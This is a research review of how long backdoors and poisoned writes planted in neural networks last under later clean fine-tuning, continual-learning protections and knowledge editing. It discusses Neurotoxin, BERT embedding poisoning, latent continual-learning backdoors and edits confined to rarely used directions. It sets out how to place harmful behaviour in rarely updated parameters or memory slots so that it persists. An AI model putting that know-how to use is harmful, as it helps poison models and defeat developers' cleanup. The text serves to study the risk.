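If clean training barely moves the parameters that hold a harmful write, the write should last. Researchers who study backdoor attacks have tested a version of this prediction by planting behaviours in weights that later clean updates tend to barely change. Most of these experiments date from 2021 and 2022 and used models that are now small or obsolete. The planted behaviour usually lasted longer, sometimes several times longer. The gain shrank to almost nothing where ordinary backdoors already faded slowly, as they did in the only GPT-style model tested.

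### Neurotoxin

*Neurotoxin* (Zhang, Panda and colleagues, 2022) studies backdoors in federated learning, in which many devices train a shared model without pooling their data. In each round, a server sends the current model to a few devices, which train it on their own data and return updates for the server to average and apply. Ten devices usually took part per round, out of between 1,000 and 8,000. An attacker who controls one of the ten can plant a backdoor by returning an update trained on poisoned examples. Once the attacker leaves, almost every update comes from clean data, so the backdoor is exposed to clean training, as in benign fine-tuning.

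To explain why ordinary backdoors fade, Zhang and colleagues imagine an attacker who has changed a single weight. The backdoor works as long as that weight keeps the attacker's value. If the clean task also uses the weight, any later round may push it back, so the chance that the backdoor survives falls with every round.

Neurotoxin tries to avoid the weights that clean training changes most. A small share of the weights accounts for most of the norm of a typical clean gradient. The attacker therefore uses the previous round's update to predict the next one, finds the k% of weights that it changed most, and sets the poisoned gradient to zero there. This adds one line of code to an existing attack. With k at 5, the attacker can still change the other 95% of the weights, so Neurotoxin avoids the most-changed weights more than it targets those that seldom change.

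Zhang and colleagues measure durability by lifespan, the number of rounds after the attacker leaves until the attack success rate falls below a threshold, normally 50%. Their main test used an LSTM, a recurrent network that predates the transformer, to predict the next word in Reddit comments. The backdoor made the model complete phrases such as "People in Athens are" with an insult. After 40 rounds of attack, the ordinary backdoor's success rate fell below 50% in 11 rounds and reached zero in 24. With Neurotoxin, it stayed above 50% for 67 rounds and above zero for more than 170. In the single-weight picture, a survival chance that halves in 11 rounds means a 6% risk of erasure per round, and one that halves in 67 rounds means about 1%.

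Avoiding more weights did not always help. With 80 rounds of attack on the same phrases, the lifespan was 44 rounds for the ordinary backdoor, 197 with k at 5, 49 with k at 25, and 6 with k at 45. A backdoor confined to too few useful weights is harder to learn, and that difficulty eventually outweighs the protection.

### How the gain varied over ten tasks

Zhang and colleagues tried ten combinations of data, model and trigger. Some of the image backdoors used unusual pictures, such as aeroplanes in one airline's colours labelled as trucks, and others used ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

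| Task | Model | Effect of Neurotoxin on lifespan |
|---|---|---|
| Next word, Reddit | LSTM | 11 rounds to 67 |
| Next word, Reddit | GPT-2 | No significant gain |
| Sentiment of tweets | LSTM | About doubled at a 75% threshold; 278 to 416 at 60% |
| Sentiment of film reviews | LSTM | Little gain |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, unusual pictures | ResNet-18 | About doubled |
| CIFAR-10 photographs, ordinary pictures | ResNet-18 | 116 to 279 |
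| CIFAR-100 photographs, unusual pictures | ResNet-18 | Not measurable, because the backdoor faded too slowly |
| CIFAR-100 photographs, ordinary pictures | ResNet-18 | 943 to 1,723 |
| Handwritten digits, unusual pictures | LeNet | Large gain; stayed above the threshold for thousands of rounds |
| Handwritten digits and letters, unusual pictures | ResNet-9 | Marginal gain |

Neurotoxin helped most where clean devices would soon have erased an ordinary backdoor, and less where those devices held little data relevant to the backdoor. The same pattern appeared within the Reddit task. When the trigger was a single common word, the ordinary backdoor lasted 32 rounds and Neurotoxin's lasted 122. With a three-word trigger, they lasted 78 and 123 rounds.

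GPT-2, a transformer with 120 million parameters, comes closest to a current language model. Ordinary backdoors lasted much longer in it than in the LSTM, so Neurotoxin had little room to improve on them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. However, the attack on GPT-2 began at round 0 and the attack on the LSTM at round 2,000, so size may not be the only reason.

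Something besides avoiding clean updates may also have made these backdoors durable. On CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues measured the curvature of the backdoor's loss, which indicates how fast the loss rises as the weights change. The sharpest curvature was 899 for the ordinary backdoor and 210 for a Neurotoxin version that lasted 405 rounds. The Neurotoxin backdoor could therefore tolerate larger changes to its weights, whatever their source, and the experiment doesn't separate this from the effect of receiving smaller changes.

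The protection also worked only against gradient updates. When the server added a little random noise to every weight, the ordinary backdoor's lifespan fell from 17 rounds to 13, and Neurotoxin's fell from 70 to 41. Noise changes a weight whether or not any input uses that weight, so it would also change an unread memory slot.

### Rare words and early layers in BERT

In two attacks from 2021, the attackers chose which weights to change more deliberately. Both used BERT, a transformer that developers fine-tuned for tasks such as judging whether a film review is positive. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Be Careful about Poisoned Word Embeddings*, changed only the row of BERT's input embedding table for a rare string such as "cf". They inserted the string into sentences, labelled all of them with the class the attacker wanted, and trained that row by gradient descent. After each step they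 rescaled the row to its original length, so that an unusual length would not reveal the change. Because no other weight changed, the model's output on any text without "cf" stayed exactly the same.

They then fine-tuned the poisoned model on clean reviews for three passes. Across four combinations of poisoning and fine-tuning data, the single-row backdoor's attack success rate afterwards was between 98.3% and 100%. An ordinary backdoor, spread over all the weights, also had a success rate of at least 94% in three of the four. In the fourth, where the backdoor was planted with short sentences and the model was then fine-tuned on long reviews, the ordinary backdoor's rate dropped to 34.6%, while the single-row version's was 98.3%. An earlier attack that penalises changes likely to cause forgetting had a rate of 98.2% in that case, so confining the backdoor to one row was not the only way to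 preserve it.

This is the closest measured case to a harmful write in an unread slot, since the row for "cf" gets no gradient in this kind of fine-tuning if the clean text never contains that string. Yang and colleagues used the Adam optimiser, which leaves such a row unchanged when there is no weight decay. The rest of BERT did change during the three passes of clean training, but the altered row still had its effect on the output. Memory slots differ in that later training can shift the query that selects them, whereas "cf" always fetches the same row.

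The second attack, from *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2021), planted a backdoor in BERT's early layers. Ordinary poisoning computes its loss from the last layer's output, so it mostly changes the later layers, as fine-tuning also does. Li and colleagues computed a poisoning loss at every layer, using one shared classifier, so that even the first layers learned to respond to the trigger.

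After three passes of clean training on short film reviews, the layerwise backdoor flipped 56.5% of triggered inputs to the attacker's label, compared with 12% for an ordinary backdoor. A clean model makes the same error on about 9% of inputs. The layerwise backdoor had little or no advantage in some other settings. When poisoning used short sentences and fine-tuning used long reviews, the rates were 15% for the layerwise backdoor and 11% for the ordinary one, both barely above a clean model's error rate. On one spam-detection task, the rates after fine-tuning were 81% and 82%, respectively.

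Li and colleagues also tested the fine-tuned model layer by layer. The representations in the early layers still gave the attacker's label on triggered inputs, but the effect weakened in the top few layers. The planted content remained, but the network had become less likely to act on it. A slot that no clean input reads could lose its influence in the same way.

How well the attacks survived depended heavily on the learning rate. These figures come from fine-tuning at 0.0001 for reviews and 0.00005 for spam. At 0.00002, all the attacks in a comparison on short reviews remained effective. The ordinary backdoor dropped below 50% by 0.00007, while the layerwise one remained effective until the rate was almost too high for the model to learn its task. The learning rate probably explains part of the difference in how ordinary backdoors fared in the two BERT studies.

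### Backdoors in models that developers keep updating

Location is only one influence on persistence. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues (2023), in *On the Permanence of Backdoors in Evolving Models*, varied the later training instead. They planted backdoors in image classifiers, then repeatedly fine-tuned the classifiers on clean images that drifted slightly with each update. They rotated handwritten digits by a further four degrees each time and shifted the colours of photographs. They measured survivability, the number of later updates (up to 14) through which the attack success rate stays above a chosen level, here 50%.

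Backdoors faded over successive updates, and faded faster when the images drifted more. Those planted during the model's initial training usually lasted longer than those planted in a later fine-tuning round. Conspicuous triggers outlasted subtle ones. Increasing the share of poisoned data helped backdoors survive up to a point, beyond which survivability fell to zero.

Raising the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.5 also cut survivability to zero, but after 15 updates accuracy on photographs had fallen from 92% to 60%. A schedule that raises the rate to a high value and then lowers it removed the backdoor within a single update in most cases and kept accuracy at 91%.

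A higher learning rate multiplies the clean gradient, so it can speed up forgetting only where that gradient is not zero. In an unread slot, it could weaken a write only through the shared parameters or weight decay. The effect of data drift is harder to predict, because new kinds of text might cause the model to read a slot that it did not read on the old text.

Li, Bhagoji and colleagues also prove that enough clean fine-tuning returns a poisoned model to the clean optimum, but their proof assumes a strongly convex loss, which curves upward in every direction and so has a single lowest point. An isolated write violates this assumption. Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, the clean loss is (a − 1)², and the harmful loss is (b − 1)². Clean training moves a to 1 but leaves b unchanged, because the clean loss does not depend on b. The theorem therefore does not show that clean training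 will remove a write from parameters that clean data never use.

### A network that gradient descent cannot change

The limiting case, in which training changes no parameters, comes from cryptography. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one that computes the same function but does not change under gradient descent, whatever loss the owner chooses.

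The construction uses three identical copies of the network, each with an output of 0 or 1. An extra node takes a majority vote, returning 1 if the three outputs add up to at least 3/2. Changing one weight inside a copy can alter that copy's output, but the other two still form a majority. The final node's threshold could also be anywhere between 0 and 3 without changing the result, because identical copies always add up to 0 or 3. A small enough change to any single weight therefore leaves the output the same for every input, so every entry of the gradient is zero and gradient descent never changes the weights. The new network is about three times the size of the old one and one layer deeper.

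The proof establishes that a behaviour can exist in a working network and be completely immune to gradient descent, but we can infer little from it about weights that a model has learned. It relies on units that switch abruptly between 0 and 1, whereas the units in language models respond gradually, so changing one weight normally changes the output slightly. The construction also freezes the whole network, including its harmless abilities, and an owner who tried to fine-tune it would notice that nothing improved. The proof also doesn't cover updates that don't come from a loss on the network's outputs, such as weight decay. If weight decay shrank the three voting weights from 1 to below 1/2 and left the threshold at 3/2, even a unanimous vote would fall short and the network would return 0 for every input.

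A less general construction in the same work is closer to a memory slot. It adds a component that checks whether the input contains a valid digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. Without a valid signature, the component stays off and the original network determines the output. Ordinary inputs never contain one, so if the component's last unit outputs exactly zero when it is off, clean data produce no gradient for the weights inside the component. Goldwasser and colleagues present this as an intuition and formally prove only the three-copy result. A memory slot outside the top k also gets no gradient, even with learned weights and ordinary smooth units.

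### Tests on newer models

No one appears to have repeated Neurotoxin's comparison on a current language model. In the closest recent attempt, *ATAAT*, Chen, Long and colleagues (2026) used OpenVLA-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They ran clean examples through the model and marked the neurons whose average activation stayed below 0.001, which accounted for about 1.8% of the tunable parameters. They then trained a backdoor into those parameters alone, using 200 poisoned examples. The attack succeeded on 72.5% and 74.8% of trials in two sets of simulated tasks, roughly twice the rate of an earlier method.

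Chen and colleagues argue that the backdoor should survive later clean training because that training would mostly update active neurons, but they report no experiment that tests this. Their results also raise doubts about how idle the chosen neurons were. On one set of tasks, a clean model completed 91.5% and the backdoored model 78.1%, although the attack changed no other weights. Average activity can miss a neuron that matters on a few inputs, and counts of how often background text reads a memory slot can miss a slot that does.

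In recent work on language models, Cui and colleagues found that representative backdoor attacks lost 50% to 70% of their effectiveness after several rounds of clean fine-tuning. To make backdoors last longer, they searched for trigger tokens that align the backdoor's gradient with the clean one. This relies on the shared parameters receiving updates, whereas isolation relies on the write's own parameters receiving none. In *BadCLIP++*, Liang, Jing and colleagues (2026) attack models that match images to text. They also aim for aligned gradients and low curvature, and do not look for idle weights.

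There is also evidence that a behaviour can last without being placed in particular weights. The backdoors in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* lasted through later training, although nobody chose which weights would hold them. The poisoned models gave the planted output on at most 0.06% of samples without the trigger. Li, Bhagoji and colleagues suspect that their image backdoors from initial training lasted longer because the model had absorbed them more broadly. If that is right, a behaviour can be made to last either by spreading it widely or by isolating it in a few unused parameters, and only the second would help a write to a few dozen slots.

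### From rarely changed weights to rarely read slots

Training can seldom change a parameter either because its gradients are small or because few inputs use it. Every input passes through BERT's early layers, and Neurotoxin's attacker avoids the weights with the largest recent updates without checking which inputs use the rest. Such weights change little only while the clean data produce small gradients for them. New data or a higher learning rate can move them at once, since every input already uses them. The row for a rare word and an unread memory slot receive no gradient until clean text uses them. If later text resembles the old, an unread slot should therefore be better protected than the weights Neurotoxin used, though this is an inference.

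The methods also differ in who chooses where the behaviour is stored. In Neurotoxin, the attacker must be able to mask the gradient during training, and the BERT and robot attacks require access to the weights. Under sparse memory finetuning, the developer's own rule selects the slots, so anyone who can get text into the training stream could have it stored in rarely read slots without knowing anything about the model.

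The rule for picking slots doesn't optimise for persistence. Yang and colleagues could put the whole backdoor in the embedding row for "cf", but someone who can only supply text has to attach the trigger to ordinary-looking examples, and the model reads slots for every token in them. If the examples are about cooking, the rule may pick slots that are rare in general text but common in recipes, and the planted response could end up partly in those. Clean training on other subjects would then leave the write intact, but a later batch of recipes could overwrite it.

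## Do methods that prevent forgetting also preserve poisoned learning?

Most of the backdoors described so far were followed by ordinary fine-tuning, which does nothing to protect what a model already knows. A developer who updates a model repeatedly will want a method that limits forgetting. Sparse memory finetuning is one of several such methods, and the older ones have been tested on poisoned data, mostly in small image classifiers. Some backdoors survived those tests almost intact, but these were usually designed to persist. Ordinary backdoors tended to fade even under methods meant to prevent forgetting.

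### How the methods work

In replay, the developer keeps some examples from earlier tasks, or trains a generator to imitate them, and mixes them into the new training data. Deep generative replay gives the new data a weight of 1/T on task T and the replayed data the rest, so on the fifth task the replayed data has 80% of the weight in the loss. In every update, the gradient from the replayed data pulls the model back towards its old answers. Replay acts only through these examples, and clean ones don't contain a trigger, so they preserve a backdoor only if their gradient happens to be compatible with it.

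Other methods penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. The best known is elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which minimises

L(θ) = L_new(θ) + λ Σᵢ Iᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

Here L_new is the loss on the new task, θᵢ* is the value of weight i at the end of the old task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The importance Iᵢ is the squared derivative of the old task's loss with respect to that weight. With λ = 1, moving a weight of importance 4 by 0.1 adds 0.04 to the loss, while moving a weight of importance 0.01 by the same amount adds 0.0001. Whether EWC protects a backdoor therefore depends on the data used to compute the importance scores. If those data are clean, a weight that affects the loss only on triggered inputs has an importance of zero. If 1% of them carry the trigger, the weight gets some protection, but far less than one that affects the loss on every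 example.

Freezing is a simpler method, in which the developer fixes some parameters and trains the rest. The fixed parameters keep whatever they store, whether or not the model ever used it on the old data. Sparse memory finetuning is an extreme case because it fixes everything except the selected slots. A behaviour can still change if it also depends on parameters that remain trainable.

### Replay and freezing in a small language model

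Cui and colleagues compared replay and freezing with ordinary updates in the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had to label film reviews as positive or negative. Their backdoor, P-Trojan, made the model reply "sorry, I cannot answer that" when a ten-token trigger followed the review. To choose the trigger, they tried many replacement tokens and kept the combination whose gradient aligned most closely with that of the clean review task. They measured both gradients at the output of the model's last layer, which takes much less computation than comparing them over all the weights.

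They then acted as an unsuspecting developer. They first fine-tuned the model on clean film reviews. This cleanup stage should favour the defender because it uses the task the attacker had targeted. Next they trained the model on mathematics word problems and short programming exercises in three ways. For replay, they mixed 2,000 clean film reviews into the new material.

| Training on the new tasks | Attack success | Film review accuracy | Mathematics accuracy | Coding accuracy |
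|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary full updates | 67% | 80.8% | 46% | 45.8% |
| Full updates with replay | 100% | 87.8% | 41% | 46.2% |
| Freezing | 100% | 95.0% | 58.2% | 9.8% |

The backdoor survived best where the model stayed accurate on film reviews. This fits Cui and colleagues' theory that aligned gradients keep the backdoor's loss low as long as the loss on the clean task doesn't rise. Ordinary updates cut film review accuracy from 94.3% to 80.8%, so the clean-task loss probably did rise there, and the attack's success fell by a third.

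The freezing result is harder to interpret because freezing seems to have kept the model from learning much of the new coding material. The frozen model scored 9.8% on coding, against 46% for a model with no backdoor. The backdoor may have survived partly because training changed the model so little. In mathematics, though, the frozen model scored about as well as the model with no backdoor (58.9%).

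Replay did not preserve backdoors in general. Cui and colleagues tested three other backdoors with the same cleanup, followed by training on the new tasks with replay. BadNet uses an arbitrary trigger of rare tokens. BadNet-CE uses a trigger chosen to make the planted response as easy as possible to learn. BadEdit changes the weights directly, as a knowledge edit does.

| Backdoor | Model | At release | After cleanup | After new tasks with replay |
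|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 46% | 0% | 0% |
| BadNet-CE | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 4% | 17% |
| BadEdit | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 53% | 54% | 52% |
| P-Trojan | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| BadNet | LLaMA3.2-1B | 87% | 4% | 2% |
| BadNet-CE | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 77% | 29% |
| BadEdit | LLaMA3.2-1B | 49% | 53% | 55% |
| P-Trojan | LLaMA3.2-1B | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Replaying clean reviews most clearly failed to preserve BadNet-CE in the LLaMA model. The backdoor still worked on 77% of triggered inputs when the new training began, but this fell to 29%. Replay seems to have preserved P-Trojan because its trigger had been tuned to agree with the film review task, and the developer replayed film reviews. BadEdit shows that a backdoor can last without such tuning, though in these two models it never worked on much more than half of the triggered inputs.

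Cui and colleagues report the comparison of ordinary updates, replay and freezing only for P-Trojan, in a single model. BadNet had already disappeared from that model during cleanup, so freezing parameters afterwards could not have preserved it. A fairer test of isolation, which matters for memory slots, would freeze the relevant parameters as soon as the backdoor was in place. The largest model had 1.5 billion parameters, and no experiment tested whether the pattern holds in models as large as current commercial ones.

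### Backdoors in the most stable neurons

In *Persistent Backdoor Attacks in Continual Learning*, Guo, Kumar and Tourani (2024) studied backdoors in classifiers that learn a series of tasks. Most of their experiments used images of digits or photographs, divided into five or ten tasks. They tested six ways of preventing forgetting. EWC and synaptic intelligence penalise changes to important weights. Learning without forgetting (LwF) penalises departures from the old model's answers to the new data. Context-dependent gating activates a different set of neurons for each task. Deep generative replay rehearses old material produced by a generator, and A-GEM rehearses stored examples.

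Standard backdoors faded under these methods. In a ResNet-18 classifier that learned five pairs of photograph classes under LwF, three such backdoors averaged success rates of 73% to 75% over the five tasks, and the rates dropped as training went on. Guo and colleagues tracked one photograph of a dog under generative replay. Each backdoor initially made the model label it as a cat, but the model labeled it correctly again at the second, third or fourth task, depending on the backdoor.

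They then built two backdoors meant to last. In the blind version, the attacker tampers with training code that the developer downloads, adding a term for triggered examples to every task's loss. This backdoor averaged 92% in the same experiment, but the altered code keeps poisoning the model in every task, so the result is little evidence that the backdoor would survive clean training.

In the latent version, the attacker controls only one task, usually the first, and all later training is clean. The attacker scores neurons by the same squared derivatives that EWC uses and treats roughly the top 2% as candidates. The attacker puts the backdoor in 70% of those candidates if the developer uses a penalty method and 90% if the developer uses replay, because weights move further under replay. In a small network trained on digits, Guo and colleagues measured an average change of 3.93 under EWC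 and 9.52 under A-GEM.

This choice of neurons can be consistent with Neurotoxin, whose attacker avoids the weights that clean training changes most, because a neuron that is important to one task may matter little to the next. Guo and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 with A-GEM and compared 200 neurons that were important for the first task with 200 random ones. Over four more tasks, the important neurons' weights changed by 0.05 on average and the random ones' by 0.36. The sets of neurons that any two tasks relied on overlapped by at most 6.4%. The selected neurons were therefore roughly comparable to low-interference slots, since one task used them heavily and the others changed them little.

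When Guo and colleagues planted the backdoor in random neurons, its loss rose sharply from the second task onwards and the attack failed, but when they planted it in the important neurons, the loss stayed low through all five tasks. This comparison, run with 20 random seeds, is some of the best evidence that a harmful behaviour lasts longer in parameters that later tasks leave alone.

Across six methods, two networks and three datasets, the latent backdoor's success rate ranged from 82% to 95%. It averaged about 91% for the four methods that Guo and colleagues class as regularisation and 89% to 91% for the two replay methods. The only language experiment used BERT with context-dependent gating to sort newsgroup posts into topics over ten tasks. The attacker added the name of the baseball player Ray Lankford to hockey posts so that the model would label them as baseball. The attack worked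 on 93.4% of triggered posts on average and on 85% after the last task.

None of these comparisons includes a model trained without any protection against forgetting, so they can't show how much the protection contributed. The latent backdoor might have lasted under plain fine-tuning too if the tasks relied on separate neurons anyway. Guo and colleagues also left out the methods most similar to memory slots and adapters, those that give each task its own new parameters.

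### False memories

Umer, Dawson and Polikar (2020), in *Targeted Forgetting and False Memory Formation in Continual Learners*, argue that an attacker can exploit EWC, because a method that retains what a model has learned will also retain misinformation. They used EWC to train a small network on five successive digit-classification tasks. The attacker left the first task clean and poisoned 1% of the images in one or more of the later tasks by adding a grey square to the corner of each image and giving it a false label. At test time, the attacker put the same square on images from the first task.

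The model still classified 96% to 99% of the unmarked images correctly, so it had not forgotten the first task, although Umer and colleagues describe the result as forced forgetting. The attack made it remember a backdoor, which carried over from a later task to the earlier one.

In one set of tasks, where each task scrambled the pixels of all ten digits in a different way, the effect was weaker than the description suggests. When only the last task was poisoned, marking half of the first task's test images lowered accuracy from 98.1% to 91.4%, which implies that the model still classified about 85% of the marked images correctly. The same calculation gives about 39% when all four later tasks were poisoned, so the poison from successive tasks seems to have added up. In the other set, where each task was to tell two digits apart, the model classified about 54% of the marked images correctly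 however many tasks were poisoned. Sending every marked image to one of the two classes would leave about half of them correct, so the attack was probably already close to its limit.

In *False Memory Formation in Continual Learners Through Imperceptible Backdoor Trigger*, Umer and Polikar (2022) made the attack stronger and harder to see. They replaced the square with a faint frame that raises pixel values from 0 to 0.03, and again poisoned 1% of the last task. On rotated digits, accuracy on marked images from the first task fell from about 88% to between 10% and 14% under three penalty methods, and from at least 95% to 11% under two kinds of generative replay. Performance on the other tasks hardly changed.

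Both studies show that protection against forgetting does not stop a model from learning a backdoor late in its training. Umer and colleagues write that the model will not forget the misinformation, but neither study tests whether the backdoor lasts, because every attack poisoned the last task and no clean training followed.

### Attacks that make a model forget

Other attacks on continual learning try to make the model lose an old ability or learn a new one badly. They plant no response whose survival one could measure. In *PACOL* (2023), for instance, flipping the labels of 1% of the training data considerably lowered accuracy on an earlier task the attacker chose. Generative replay was more vulnerable to this attack than the penalty methods.

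Pawlak, Twardowski and colleagues, in *Addressing The Devastating Effects Of Single-Task Data Poisoning In Exemplar-Free Continual Learning* (2025; conference proceedings 2026), assume an attacker who controls the data for one task, can't see the model and knows nothing about the other tasks. The attacker applies standard image distortions such as blur and leaves the labels correct. In the more damaging version, the attacker distorts only half of the classes, so the model learns to tell classes apart by the distortion.

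They tested this on five pairs of photograph classes under LwF, with the third pair poisoned. By the end of training, accuracy was 18.5 percentage points lower than in a clean run on the earlier classes and 13.7 points lower on the later classes, whose data were clean. When they trained a model on all the classes at once, the same poison barely affected accuracy on the other classes. Some of the harm therefore lasted through two clean tasks and weakened the model's later learning.

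When Pawlak and colleagues raised the strength of the protection tenfold, the poison's damage to later tasks fell from 12.6 to 7.4 points, but its damage to earlier tasks rose from 3.1 to 7.1, perhaps because the model had kept more that it could lose. They point out that a model's risk of poisoning falls as its ability to learn falls, and that a model that never changes can't be poisoned.

### Protection covers what the protected data use

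*Continual Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlation* (Lee, Jung and Moon, 2023) studies accidental bias, and it comes closest to measuring what protection does to unwanted learning because it includes plain fine-tuning as a baseline. The experiment split 100 classes of photographs into ten tasks. In the biased version of the first task, up to 99% of the images in half of the classes were grey and up to 99% in the other half were in colour, so the model could use colour as a shortcut. The other nine tasks were unbiased. After the last task, Lee, Jung and Moon took images from the tenth task that the model classified correctly, switched them between colour and grey, and counted how often the answer became wrong.

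The error rate was higher whenever the first task had been biased, and the difference was largest when the developer's settings favoured keeping old knowledge over learning new. In shorter runs of two tasks, most forgetting-prevention methods passed on more of the first task's bias than plain fine-tuning did. However, the more strongly a method preserved old knowledge, the less a biased second task affected the first, and a method that froze the old task's weights prevented this effect completely.

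The bias in Lee and colleagues' study helped the model classify images from the first task, which the developer was protecting, so any method that preserved performance on those images was likely to preserve the bias too. A backdoor has no such connection to the protected task unless the attacker creates one. P-Trojan's trigger created it through the gradients, and Guo and colleagues' latent backdoor did so by occupying neurons that the clean task needed. BadNet and BadNet-CE had neither connection, and replaying clean reviews did not preserve them.

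Replay and LwF act through examples, so they also protect whatever affects the weights in a similar way to those examples. EWC protects particular weights, so it also protects a harmful behaviour that relies on them. Only freezing protects everything, because it holds parameters fixed regardless of what they do. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026) makes the related point that full fine-tuning removes more of a backdoor than LoRA does, because it overwrites the poisoned weights directly, while LoRA leaves the original weights in place.

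Resemblance can also help a defender. Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* that only training closely aligned with the backdoor task and largely unrelated to the clean task can remove a backdoor completely. If we distinguish how much two tasks overlap from whether they agree, this is compatible with Cui and colleagues' claim that alignment preserves a backdoor. Training on inputs that resemble triggered ones strongly affects the backdoor, weakening it if the labels are correct and strengthening it if they are the attacker's.

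Replay brings a further risk if the stored examples are poisoned. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) describes an attacker who changes the labels in the replay store of a system that detects network intrusions. After one break-in, the developer rehearses the false labels in every later update. The same could happen without an attacker if a developer saved recent training text for replay and some of it was false.

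Sparse memory finetuning protects slots as freezing does, by not updating them, so a harmful write in an unselected slot stays there regardless of what it resembles. If the developer also replayed ordinary web text, the model would seldom read that slot, so the replay would neither reinforce nor erase the write. Replaying the text that produced the write would select its slots again and strengthen the harmful response. Both points are inferences, since none of these studies used a memory layer.

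## When is an isolated write easier to lose?

Knowledge editing provides some of the best evidence that isolation can fail to preserve a write. Editing methods try to change one fact without disturbing anything else, yet later fine-tuning on unrelated data removes many of their edits. Some of the lost edits were in directions that the editing method had selected because existing knowledge barely used them.

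### How an edit changes one fact

Most editing methods change the second weight matrix, W, of a feed-forward network. For each token, the first half of the network produces a list of numbers k, and the output is v = Wk. These methods treat k as a key that encodes a subject and a relation, such as "the latest Olympic Games were held in", and v as the value that encodes the answer. The key is computed from the input, like the query in a memory layer, and W has no separate slots.

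To change a fact with key k₁, the editor finds a value v₁ that makes the model give the new answer, and then a change Δ for which (W + Δ)k₁ = v₁. The simplest solution is

Δ = (v₁ − Wk₁)k₁ᵀ / (k₁ᵀk₁)

The editing method ROME uses this formula for one fact at a time. Its successor, MEMIT, fits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers.

Suppose each key has two numbers, the output has one, and W is (2, 1). All existing facts use the key (1, 0), which gives an output of 2. The fact to change has the key (0.6, 0.8), which also gives 2 but should give 4. The formula adds (1.2, 1.6) to W. The edited fact now gives 4, but the output for the old key has risen from 2 to 3.2, so the edit has damaged old knowledge.

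*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) avoids this damage by confining Δ to the null space of the old keys, the set of directions in which those keys have no component. In the example, that leaves only the second number free. Adding (0, 2.5) to W raises the result for the edited fact by 2.5 × 0.8 = 2 and leaves the result for the old key unchanged. In real models, the method estimates the old keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts and keeps the directions those keys barely use, so the null space is only approximate. After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, the model preferred the new answer to the original for 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's.

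### Edits after fine-tuning

Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, tested whether edits survive fine-tuning. They made 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, using MEMIT, AlphaEdit or MEND, which trains a separate network to compute edits. They then fine-tuned the models, mostly on commonsense questions, with LoRA, with DoRA (a variant that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately), or by updating every parameter. The table shows the results for 1,000 edits from zsRE, a set of factual questions. An edit counts as successful only if the new answer is the model's top choice.

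| Model | Editing method | Success before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99% | 85% | 85% | 99% |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99% | 85% | 82% | 99% |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 78% | 44% | 45% | 81% |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93% | 55% | 55% | 25% |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51% | 47% | 46% | 10% |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93% | 50% | 52% | 24% |

Averaged over these models and all three numbers of edits, full fine-tuning removed 38% of the editing success, DoRA 30% and LoRA 29%. Much of the full fine-tuning average comes from Llama 2, which lost 74%, while GPT-J lost only 4.5%. GPT-J lost several times more under LoRA and DoRA, so the ranking of the methods depends on the model. Edits made in larger batches were usually easier to lose. After LoRA, GPT-J kept about 90% of its MEMIT success with 100 edits, 85% with 1,000 and 69% with 10,000. MEND's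 edits were also partly lost, with DoRA cutting their success in Llama 3.1 from 82% to 63% with 1,000 edits.

LoRA doesn't change the original weights, so the edited weights in Llama 2 were the same after LoRA training as before, even though AlphaEdit's success had dropped from 93% to 50%. The adapter had outweighed the edit without erasing it. Removing the adapter would restore all the edits, including the harmful ones.

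Fine-tuning also made some failed edits work. Cheng and colleagues tried to change the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The edited model answered "United States", but after fine-tuning it answered "English". They suggest that another edit in the same batch had suppressed the word and that fine-tuning removed the conflict. A harmful edit that fails a test at release could therefore start working later, though the examples are too few to show how often this happens.

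### Does the null space make edits fragile?

Cheng and colleagues report that AlphaEdit's edits decay more than MEMIT's. They suggest that the null space is the cause, because existing knowledge doesn't use its directions and later fine-tuning can therefore write new or conflicting content there without increasing the loss.

The suggestion is incomplete, because the lack of a penalty does not by itself change a weight. The gradient for W is the output's gradient multiplied by the key, so a clean input changes W only along its own key. In the example, text with the key (1, 0) can change only the first number in W, and AlphaEdit's edit is entirely in the second. Training can overwrite the edit only if the new data has keys with a component in the supposedly empty direction. That could easily happen, since the 100,000 Wikipedia facts may not represent a new task's data.

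The edited answer can also change while the edit stays intact. After AlphaEdit's change, W is (2, 3.5). If clean training lowers the first number by 0.5, the output for the edited fact falls from 4 to 3.7, because that fact's key also has a component in the common direction. AlphaEdit therefore guarantees that the edit does not disturb old facts, but not that later training on old facts will leave the edited answer unchanged.

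The arithmetic suggests that an edit confined to the null space is also more sensitive to its key drifting toward the common direction, because the edit no longer points in the same direction as its key. Suppose training in earlier layers shifts the edited fact's key from (0.6, 0.8) to (0.8, 0.6). AlphaEdit's change now adds 1.5 instead of 2, a loss of 25%. The unprojected change, (1.2, 1.6), adds 1.92, a loss of 4%. Nobody has tested whether this sensitivity explains the losses in real models.

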